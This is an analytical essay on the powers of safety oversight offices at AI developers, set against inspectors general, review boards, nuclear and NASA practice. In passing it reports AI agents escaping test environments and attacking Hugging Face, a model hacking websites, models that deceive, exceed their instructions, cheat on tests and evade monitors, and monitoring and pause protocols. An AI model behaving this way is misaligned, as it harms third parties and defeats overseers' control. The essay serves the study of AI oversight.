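These are professional rules, though, and a company adopts them by choice, usually in a charter that its board approves. A research lead who refuses to hand over logs may be breaking company policy but probably not the law. The head of audit can report the refusal to the board and note the missing logs in the audit report.

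The Inspector General Act gives US inspectors general timely access to all records available to their departments that relate to the programmes they oversee. After a dispute in 2015 over what "all" meant, Congress specified that only a law expressly naming inspectors general can limit this right. If an official unreasonably refuses access, the inspector general reports the refusal to the head of the department and can tell Congress.

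Inspectors general can also subpoena documents from contractors, banks, grant recipients and others outside government. If a contractor ignores the subpoena, a federal court can order it to comply. An oversight office at an AI developer has no subpoena power, so to see how a supplier screens its workers, it depends on the inspection rights in the company's contract with that supplier.

The statute requires inspectors general to use means other than subpoenas to get records from federal agencies, so when a department refuses to hand over records, an inspector general has a legal right to them but can't enforce it with a subpoena. The heads of a few departments, including Defense and Justice, can also block an inquiry to protect matters such as intelligence, although Congress then receives the reasons.

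Testimony is harder to get than documents. Most inspectors general can put a witness under oath but, unlike the Defense Department's, cannot compel people outside the government to testify. Federal employees generally have to cooperate or face discipline, but they can refuse to give answers that might incriminate them unless the government agrees not to use those answers to prosecute them. Once an official resigns, most inspectors general can no longer compel that person to testify. A witness who knowingly lies about a material fact commits a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

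A company could do some of this faster. A chief executive who supports the oversight office can order every employee to answer its questions by the next day and can give it access to any internal system within minutes. But the same chief executive can withdraw the order just as quickly, and it is not usually a crime for employees to lie to the office's staff.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

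The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the Safety and Security Committee require reports and information from the company's leadership. This is a real power because leaders can't refuse a request by saying the matter is outside the committee's remit, but the information still comes from the people the committee oversees. The clause does not mention questioning engineers in private or reading logs directly. A committee that relies on it will mostly learn what management knows and chooses to include, much like the uninformed board in Aghion and Tirole's model.

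Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) lets staff bypass senior management by reporting possible breaches of the policy to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer, anonymously or under their own names. The company promises to investigate promptly, correct confirmed breaches, document each report and protect the person who made it from retaliation. It also promises that non-disparagement agreements will not stop anyone from raising safety concerns. This contractual promise is separate from any statutory whistleblower protections.

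The board receives a quarterly update on these reports, including those the company has not substantiated. Otherwise, an executive could keep a complaint from the board by finding it groundless. Anthropic must notify the board promptly of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, rather than wait for the quarterly update.

The policy does not specify who investigates or how much detail the quarterly updates contain. If an executive wrongly dismisses a complaint in the first week of a quarter, the directors might not hear of it for nearly three months, and the model could be in use by then. The channel is for reporting breaches of the policy, so an engineer who spots a danger that the policy overlooks has a less obvious place to report it.

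Anthropic must also share each final risk report, unredacted, with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all staff who hold regular clearance. Before July 2026, the policy required Anthropic to give the unredacted report to everyone with that clearance. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the need to limit access to some highly sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues try to address the same security concern with tiers.

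Two hundred readers are still a useful check, because if an executive leaves out an embarrassing test, one of them may have worked on it and notice the omission. Under the policy, these employees are expected to raise concerns if the published version hides too much, but the policy does not specify who chooses them or whether they must include safety staff. For an earlier risk report on the model Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the redacted passages to an internal Stress-Testing Team. Critics inside the company can also reach the directors, because the chief executive and the RSO must pass on the internal feedback on a risk report along with their decision.

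The policy does not expressly give the RSO the right to demand logs or interview staff, and it sets no deadline for teams to answer. The RSO is probably senior enough that most teams would cooperate, but if one didn't, the RSO could not cite a clause requiring it to.

Anthropic has described the access of some outsiders more precisely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to Reuters, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

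Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. If six outsiders can have METR's level of access without putting the weights at risk, it is harder to argue that an internal office cannot. The arrangement with METR was only weeks old in early December 2026, so it is too soon to know whether METR's staff get what they ask for when a request is awkward.

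### Checking a report against the records

METR's earlier terms show how limited access to information restricts a review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its publication review. Even so, reviewers who have only a report can test its reasoning but can't easily see what it leaves out.

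Anthropic asked an instance of its model Claude Mythos 5 to review the same section, with access to many internal Slack channels, confidential documents and the company's source code, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. The 24-minute review found the section honest and broadly accurate, but found one passage more reassuring than the full facts supported. That passage relied on a data-exclusion mechanism that had repeatedly failed for a body of alignment research.

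The section assessed the trustworthiness of models including Mythos 5, so that model's overall verdict of honesty deserves little weight. Its finding about the failed mechanism is better evidence, because employees could check it against the records. A human reviewer with the same access could also have found the failure, but would have needed more than 24 minutes.

### Questions nobody asked

Wide access to information does not help much if nobody thinks to look in the right place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed such a failure. Anthropic uses filters, called classifiers, to block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talked to its models and rated the answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*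 (Constantin, 2026) reports that around 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Suppliers had vetted the contractors, but many suppliers could not have screened out even a low-level malicious actor.

Anthropic published a risk report in February, while the filters were still off. The Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) notes that the report did not treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk. An oversight office could have demanded and received every document behind that report without learning that the filters were off.

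Staff can also give honest answers that are wrong. Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards the model partly on the basis of that reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, and the reasoning loses its value as evidence. In the August report, Anthropic admitted that it had repeatedly exposed the reasoning to the reward process by accident. For Mythos Preview, this happened in an estimated 5.1 per cent of the episodes in one stage of training. If an overseer had asked the training team earlier whether the problem was fixed, the team would have sincerely said yes, because the company believed it had removed almost all the sources of the leak. It later found more.

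Mowshowitz describes another case in *Anthropic Risk Report*. During Anthropic's tests, a model had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. The company noticed only during a large retrospective review, which it started because of events at OpenAI. Anthropic's argument that risk is low relies partly on automated monitoring to catch bad behavior by a model, and Mowshowitz reasonably asks how sure the company can be that it would notice.

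An office can reduce this problem by first listing everything it might need to examine. Gomez and colleagues recommend that auditors build this inventory by mapping the ways a given harm could come about and identifying the safeguards at each step. For biological weapons, the inventory would cover every way anyone can reach a capable model, including the feedback platforms, and the safeguards that should be running on each one.

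The people who compile the list may share the company's blind spots, so an office can compare it with records kept for a different purpose. For example, if a company pays suppliers for the work of 50,000 contractors, an auditor could read the invoices and ask what those contractors use.

A company sometimes learns of a problem from outsiders before its own staff notice it. In April 2026, an external report alerted Anthropic that workers at a data-labelling supplier had exploited a flaw to get a key to Mythos Preview, which was not public. Clubic reports that Anthropic shut the access down within 90 minutes of finding out, but it had been open for several weeks. Since the company could act quickly once it knew, stronger powers to stop activity would have made little difference here.

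### Alerts nobody recorded

The second cause of the contractor case was a setting, meant only for internal use, that had switched off both the filters' blocking and the logging of their alerts. Constantin explains that no flagged exchange reached any review system, and staff could find one only by going back to the raw transcripts. An overseer who asked for all alerts from the feedback platforms would have received an empty file and could have taken this to mean that there were no problems.

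Anthropic could reconstruct much of what had happened because it still had the transcripts. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, review everything the human users had written in the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate exercises in attacking the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the exercises. Clubic reports that they found no clearly malicious use, although a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

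This is fairly reassuring about the past, but it depends on one model's judgment of which transcripts a human should read. Anthropic concluded that similar problems it does not know about are now more likely. It raised its estimate of chemical and biological weapons risk from "very low" to low but not negligible.

A direct test could have found the fault much earlier. Someone in the oversight office could have logged in as a contractor, typed a request that the filters should block, and checked whether an alert arrived. The test would have required access to the live system and a few minutes, and nobody would have needed to know that the setting existed.

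Anthropic's policy includes a plan to keep far more records. The company wants to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or models. The policy ties this plan to a future threshold, when AI can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is not close to completing the set of measures that includes this plan.

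The company also has to keep the records long enough. Gomez and colleagues include an invented audit finding in which a developer deletes the details of an incident under its normal retention rules before investigators get to them. They suggest keeping flagged sessions longer, for instance 90 days. That rule would not have been enough at Anthropic, because the flags were missing for eleven months and the company needed ordinary, unflagged transcripts.

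## The power to stop work or require changes

Suppose a safety team obtains records of a model's abandoned tests nine days before launch, showing that the model sometimes gave useful help with a biological weapon. The team wants a month to fix the problem. Whether it gets the month depends on what kind of power the company has given it. Company policies are often vague about this, using words such as "oversee" and "review" that could mean anything from commenting on a launch to blocking it.

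### From advice to orders

The weakest power is advice. The team can recommend that the head of product delay a launch, but the head of product can still launch on schedule.

A duty to respond in writing makes it slightly harder to refuse a recommendation. The head of product must answer by a set date and explain any refusal. US law gives the transportation secretary a similar duty. The secretary has 90 days to reply to a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and must give reasons for rejecting any part of it. The secretary can still refuse, but the refusal is public, so anyone can read it after a later crash.

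If a company requires sign-off from its safety or audit team, a launch can't go ahead until the team approves it. A temporary hold stops work already under way while someone finds out what is wrong. A veto lets the team prevent a launch altogether. A team that can order a remedy can also decide what has to change, for example by making the company retrain the model.

| Power | What triggers it | Who can lift it | How people evade it |
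|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A request, or the office's own concern | Nobody needs to, because the decision-maker can ignore it | They consult the office too late, or about only part of the plan |
| Duty to respond in writing | A formal recommendation | The decision-maker, by answering | They reply in stock phrases, or accept the advice and never act on it |
| Required sign-off | The work reaches a set point, such as launch | The office, by signing, or whoever can waive the rule | They call the release a preview or a minor update, so that the rule doesn't apply |
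| Temporary hold | An alarm, an accident or a missing record | The office or a named manager; some holds also expire | They clear the alarm without investigating, or argue about whether it counts while the work continues |
| Veto | The office finds the work too dangerous | The office, or a superior with express power to overrule it | They resubmit the plan with small changes, or move the work to a unit the office doesn't cover |
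| Order to remedy | The office finds a fault | The office, once it has checked the repair, or an appeal body | They make a token change, or take so long that the product is obsolete |

A required sign-off and a veto differ mainly when the office is too busy to act. A launch that needs the office's signature then has to wait, while one subject only to a veto goes ahead unless someone finds the time to object. An understaffed office is therefore much stronger when its sign-off is required, though it will also face more pressure to sign quickly.

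The power to order a remedy adds less than it seems to, because an office that can refuse approval can also say what changes it would accept. Ordering remedies can also leave the office judging its own work. A safety team that designs the fix for a faulty filter, for example, will later have to judge whether that fix works.

### Ethics boards, drug plants and reactors

US universities and hospitals that run federally funded research on people generally have to send it to an institutional review board, a committee of at least five people, one of whom must have no other tie to the institution. Under the federal regulations, the board can approve a study, require changes or disapprove it. Section 46.112 of title 45 allows the institution's officials to reject a study that the board has approved, but bars them from approving one that it hasn't.

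A university president who wants a $10 million drug trial therefore can't approve it without the board's agreement. The president or the researchers have to persuade the board, which must explain any rejection in writing and let the researchers reply. The board can also suspend a study later if researchers break its conditions or a participant suffers unexpected serious harm.

People do get round these boards. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, made up a medical device and sent a plan for testing it to three commercial boards. Two rejected the plan and one approved it, so a sponsor rejected by one board could have got approval from another. Others avoid review because their work falls outside the definition of research that a board must review. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see how this affected their moods.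 Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided that its board didn't need to review the experiment because Facebook had run it for internal purposes.

An AI developer could adopt a rule like section 46.112, under which the chief executive may stop a launch that the safety office has approved but may not approve one that it has rejected. But the developer could later delete the rule, whereas a university that overrode its review board would risk losing its federal research money.

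Drug makers have a closer equivalent, because the people with the power are ordinary employees. Under 21 CFR 211.22, every manufacturer must have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also has the authority to review production records, so it can look for problems itself. No clause in the regulation lets a plant manager release a batch the unit has rejected. If a company sold the batch anyway, the law would treat the drugs as adulterated, and selling adulterated drugs is a crime.

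A factory can still undermine its quality unit by retesting a failed batch until it passes. In *United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993), a federal court ruled that a company can't discard a failing result this way without investigating it. An AI team could do something similar by rerunning a safety evaluation with slightly different prompts and reporting the best score. Quality units can also check a drug against a specification that states how much of the active ingredient each tablet should contain. Nobody has an equally precise specification for a safe model, so a research lead has far more room to dispute a safety team's rejection.

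Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 requires that the people who check quality at nuclear plants have enough "authority and organizational freedom" to identify problems, propose or start solutions, and verify that the solutions work. They must report to a level of management high enough to keep them independent of cost and schedule when those conflict with safety.

Appendix B provides for hold points, which are stages in the work that nobody may pass without the consent of a designated representative, but it doesn't give every inspector a general veto. An owner might place a hold point just before workers pour concrete over steel, because inspectors can't see the steel afterward. For a serious fault, the owner must also find the cause and prevent a repeat.

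Whether authority is "sufficient" is a matter of opinion until something goes wrong. At the Zimmer plant in Ohio, federal investigators found that quality inspectors had been harassed and that the owner had badly neglected quality assurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission fined the owner in 1981 and halted safety-related construction the next year. The owners eventually converted the almost finished nuclear plant to burn coal. Inspectors with more authority would have slowed the project, but probably by much less than the halt and the conversion did.

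### NASA after Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers did not pursue them. The shuttle broke apart on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The accident investigation board criticised NASA for letting the shuttle programme's managers control and waive technical requirements while they were also responsible for the schedule. It recommended a separate technical authority that would control the requirements, grant all waivers and have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

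NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, who report through a different chain from the project managers. Before a project proceeds with a risk to people that remains after safeguards, NASA's rules require the technical authority to agree that the risk is acceptable, the people who will bear it to consent, and the project manager to accept it formally.

In June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the Columbia accident, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching because foam on part of the fuel tank could still break off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely. One safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin judged the odds correctly, but the procedure recorded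 the disagreement and made clear who had accepted the risk.

### Influence without a veto

Margo Schlanger, a law professor who ran the civil rights office of the Department of Homeland Security in 2010 and 2011, has studied what an office can do without a veto. In *Offices of Goodness* (2014), Schlanger uses that name for an office that an agency sets up to protect a value its main work tends to push aside, such as civil liberties in a department that guards the border. These offices advise the agency and depend on it.

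Schlanger argues that offices without the power to stop work or require changes can still influence decisions. They join the meetings where officials draft a plan, comment before anyone signs it, train operating staff and investigate complaints. Allies in Congress and campaign groups help, because officials take advice more seriously when outsiders may ask how they responded to it.

An advisory role has an advantage over a veto. A product team might bring a rough plan to a safety adviser it expects to help, while the training data is still easy to change. It might show an office with a veto only a finished model and a prepared defence.

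An office can lose this kind of influence if its staff object so often that officials stop inviting them. It can also lose influence if its staff work hard to stay welcome, because they may come to see problems as the operating staff do and stop raising the objections the office was created to raise. Schlanger's remedies include hiring people strongly committed to the office's purpose and keeping up their ties to outside groups.

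The office Schlanger once ran is also a warning, because Homeland Security moved to cut nearly all its staff in March 2025. A veto would not have prevented that. But leaders can quietly ignore advice they dislike, whereas to get around a required signature they have to fire the person who signs or change the rule, and other people may notice.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, with Sam Altman as a member. In September 2024 OpenAI rebuilt the committee without Altman, under Zico Kolter. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", including by delaying a release until the company had addressed safety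 concerns.

Later descriptions of this power vary. In a February 2025 document, OpenAI (2025) said the committee had the authority to delay a release, without mentioning the full board. That November, Fortune (2025) published an Associated Press interview with Kolter that described a four-person panel that can halt releases. Kolter himself said in the interview, as relayed by the news agency UNB, that the committee can request delays. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) says the committee has final authority over releases.

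These would be quite different powers. A request is only advice, but a delay that lasts until the committee is satisfied is a veto in practice, because the committee could stay dissatisfied indefinitely. If the full board has to agree, the committee can't block anything alone. The attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened the committee's position in 2025, but Kolter declined to say in the interview whether the committee had ever delayed a release. Confidentiality may be reasonable for a committee that discusses security weaknesses, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the committee has ever used its power.

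In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and has worked on testing frontier models for the US government. According to Jordan News, he has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The committee now has a second technical expert who is unlikely to approve a launch out of optimism.

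The OpenAI Foundation confirmed that Kolter remained chair but did not list the other members, so the committee has five members if the three others from 2024 all still serve. Like Kolter, Christiano attends the operating company's board only as a non-voting observer. Christiano also remains a senior technical adviser in government, and in that job will stay out of matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

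Christiano probably arrived too late to help decide whether to release Astra, the most dangerous model OpenAI had yet considered for release. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating and stated that the safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, about a week before news of Christiano's appointment.

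Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leadership decides and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, mentions the committee. The committee may well have questioned the evidence on Astra closely, but the public doesn't know whether it approved the release, attached conditions or just received a briefing. Astra was the first model at the Critical level, and OpenAI could easily have published a sentence on the committee's decision.

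At the end of September OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions when pursuing a task.

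This is good evidence for Schlanger's view, since OpenAI canceled a planned October launch because of test results from a staff team with no published veto. But the decision came during weeks of bad publicity about OpenAI's agents, when leaders had unusual reasons to listen. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects that the company seems to have made it alone.

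### The 30-minute rule

Some dangers develop too fast for any committee to respond in time. In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents (AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks) got out of a closed test environment, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and stopped it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI later conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

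OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced a new procedure. Automated monitors check a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity".

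The rule covers reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and evaluations when they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, OpenAI requires the monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

The most useful part of the August rule is that it makes stopping the default when staff are uncertain. Anyone who wants to continue has to show that the alarm is false. In June, staff had let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it.

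However, "expected to" is weaker than "must", and OpenAI did not specify which of the three teams decides. The research team has the most to lose from a pause, although it may also know best what the model was doing. Press accounts made the rule sound firmer. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the procedures call for an immediate pause, and in September Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic.

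The difference mattered on 20 September, when an agent in a training run reached the internet without permission. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run did not stop automatically, though OpenAI had expected it to, and that staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. If the 30-minute limit applied to this alert, the team missed it by about two hours.

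OpenAI called the incident much less severe than some earlier ones, but it was the first to test the strengthened controls. The people on duty apparently had enough information and the technical means to stop the run, but they did not clearly understand who had to stop it.

Fortune reports that Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to leave or exploit a test environment, ends the task and then alerts a person. Anthropic can automate this decision because a false alarm stops only one task, whereas pausing a whole training run can idle thousands of chips.

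### Who decided on the 2026 pauses

On 18 August, OpenAI described its first training pause, which had already ended. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it improved security. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

The available evidence suggests that OpenAI's leadership chose to pause. The company wrote that it "wanted to take the time necessary" and named no office that had ordered the pause. Chief scientist Jakob Pachocki presented the changes to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Altman said it was a good time to slow down, in an interview quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

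The slowdown on Astra was a partial exception. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, so a written rule did constrain the company. But OpenAI's leadership decides whether a model has reached the level at which the rule applies, and the company can rewrite the framework.

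OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September, five days after the agent reached the internet. It stopped all training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models, and abandoned further training of the model involved. The company's safety case, the written argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. Once that proved false, OpenAI no longer had a good argument for continuing. An oversight office could similarly list the assumptions behind each approval and withdraw the approval when one of them fails.

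Even then, OpenAI said it had "subsequently decided" on the wider pause, not that a rule had triggered it automatically. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that work would resume once the company had confirmed the repair and attacked its own systems again to look for weaknesses. Those conditions can be checked, but a separate statement quoted by Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, set a looser one, that OpenAI would resume when it was "confident" of its additional safeguards. Under both statements, OpenAI itself judges whether it is ready.

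In August Anthropic maintained that its safeguards prevented the sort of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. It also suspended general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

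Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's policy doesn't seem to have forced it either, since in February the company had weakened its earlier commitment to pause (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). The Responsible Scaling Officer may have argued for the delay or helped to design it. But Amodei announced it as the company's choice, and nothing public suggests that the officer could have imposed it without his agreement.

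A voluntary pause can protect people just as well as a compelled one, and leaders who want to stop can do so within hours, but they can also restart when they like. OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after telling the public it was on hold. It had written the requirements for the restart itself, and it judged for itself that it had met them. About three weeks later, an agent in a training run reached the internet. OpenAI may have had good reasons to restart, but no office is known to have had the power to rule that it was too soon.

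### Danger before release

None of these incidents depended on a model being released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test, for which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. A committee that could only block launches would have had no occasion to act.

Ordinary use by a company's own staff can also reveal problems that testing missed. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model trained to work on a task for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI suspended staff access, wrote new evaluations and added monitoring before restoring some access.

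A company that withholds a model from the public may still run it internally. When OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, it did not say whether internal testing would continue (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). A model that tends to exceed its instructions could also do harm inside the company, particularly if staff give it access to code and internal systems.

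The OpenAI Foundation says the Safety and Security Committee governs safety practices "across all of OpenAI", which should include training and internal use. But in its published statements on what the committee can delay, OpenAI mentions only releases. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a wider formal remit, which includes development.

OpenAI has since added an earlier check. It reports that Astra and similar models must pass a "blocking" alignment evaluation before staff can use them. This puts a required sign-off in the right place, though OpenAI has not published who judges borderline results or who can waive the check. A fuller version would add hold points, like those in the nuclear industry, before each large training run, before a model first gets tools or internet access, and before each big increase in the number of staff using it.

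### What stopping costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring alone takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The company said the stricter security rules also brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

A pause can delay safety work, because alignment researchers need to run the same models. OpenAI dealt with this by moving safety and alignment projects into its new secure environments first. Delaying a release can also keep an older, worse-behaved model in use. Customers kept using GPT-5.6 Sol while Astra's release was delayed. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. It reported that Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did.

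However, Astra is far better at hacking, and OpenAI found it harder to monitor. When instructed to evade the monitors in tests, it sometimes succeeded. This also limits the 30-minute rule, which can stop something only after a monitor detects it.

A delay may also have little benefit. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the weeks to secure its systems.

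False alarms are hard to avoid when violations are rare. Suppose one training task in 10,000 involves a violation, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of violations but flags 0.1 per cent of the other tasks. Out of 10,000 tasks, it will flag about one violation and ten other tasks, so only about 9 per cent of its alerts are correct.

It can still make sense to stop every time. If $p$ is the probability that an alert is real, $H$ the harm that stopping would prevent and $C$ the cost of a pause, stopping is worthwhile when

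$$pH > C$$

If a pause costs $100,000 and a violation would do $5 million of damage, the company should pause whenever the probability $p$ that an alert reflects a real violation is above 2 per cent. At 9 per cent, each pause prevents an expected $450,000 of damage. But staff who have investigated ten harmless alerts in a row will probably spend less time on the eleventh. Shorter pauses would help more than telling staff to stay vigilant, because a team that loses only ten minutes has little reason to object.

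OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including defending computer systems against attack. An office that looks only at the harm it prevents will tend to make its safeguards too sensitive, so someone should also count the useful work stopped by false alarms.

The power to stop work can also make it less clear who is responsible for that work, which was Hamilton's objection to shared decisions. Once a safety office has to approve every launch, the product team may check its work less carefully because it expects the office to catch any mistake, while the office may assume that the engineers would have mentioned anything serious. NASA's rules guard against this by requiring the manager to formally accept the risk even after the technical authority has agreed to it, so the manager can't later claim that someone else made the decision.

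OpenAI's 30-minute rule has the same weakness, since it pages three teams and requires all of them to act. It would be safer to name one person on each shift who must stop the run when the time is up, without needing permission. Restarting could require approval from a second person, outside the stopped team and with no stake in the run. The person on duty would then risk only a few lost hours by stopping too soon, and nobody in a hurry could restart the run alone.

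## Appointment, removal, pay and budget

A person with the power to stop a training run still has a manager, a salary and usually equity in the company. A chief executive who dislikes how the head of safety uses a veto can weaken it without repealing it, by waiting for the head's term to end and appointing someone more agreeable, or by offering the head a better job elsewhere in the company. The chief executive can also move half of the safety office's engineers to product work and give its chips to a team with a deadline. The safety policy would still list the veto, but the office would have nobody willing to use it, or no test results to justify using it.

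### How people and money weaken an office

A chief executive who appoints the head of safety can usually get a sympathetic one by choosing the qualified candidate who is most optimistic about the company's models. In a more blatant case, Paul Moore, who ran regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, warned its board that it was growing too fast. HBOS dismissed him and, by his account to Parliament, gave his job to a sales manager who had never worked in risk. HBOS denied that the warnings were the reason, and the accountants KPMG rejected Moore's complaint. The bank nearly failed in 2008, and a rival took it over in an emergency deal.

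When terms are short, an executive can drop a critic by declining to reappoint them, without giving a reason. Long, staggered terms make this harder. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve serve 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years, so a president who serves four years can normally replace only two governors as terms expire. If a developer appointed a five-member safety panel for five years each, with one term ending each year, a new chief executive would need about three years to choose a majority. The same rule would keep a poor appointee in place for years, which is a drawback in a field where knowledge of last year's models quickly becomes outdated.

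Most American employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason, but for-cause protection limits dismissal to stated grounds such as neglect or misconduct. In a company, this protection is usually a term in an employment contract. Courts rarely order a company to keep an executive it wants to dismiss, and award money instead. If the contract promises an officer $5 million for dismissal without cause, and keeping the officer would mean a month's delay that costs the company $200 million, the clause probably won't prevent the dismissal.

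A rule about who must approve a removal may offer more protection. A 2013 European directive bars banks from removing the head of risk management without prior approval from the directors who supervise management. But an employer can also get rid of a critic by offering them another job. Lehman Brothers moved its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, to government relations in 2007, about a year before it went bankrupt.

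Executives can punish a safety officer's objections through bonuses and promotions. Owning company shares also discourages objections, even if no executive applies pressure. If an officer owns $4 million of shares and news of a delay would cut their price by 5 per cent, an objection that causes a delay would cost the officer $200,000. Shares also give the officer a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, but the harm to the public could far exceed the value of the officer's shares.

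OpenAI's standard exit papers once allowed it to threaten departing employees with the loss of vested equity, which they had already earned. They risked losing it if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. After Vox reported this in May 2024, OpenAI released most former employees from those agreements. It later told US senators that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. The senators had also asked about its ability to exclude critics from organised sales of staff shares, but it replied only about cancellation.

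An oversight office at an AI developer also needs computing power, because its staff test a model by running it, often many thousands of times. The executives who allocate chips to research and products usually allocate them to safety as well. Every team wants more chips than it gets, so outsiders can't easily tell whether an executive is deliberately giving a safety team too few.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

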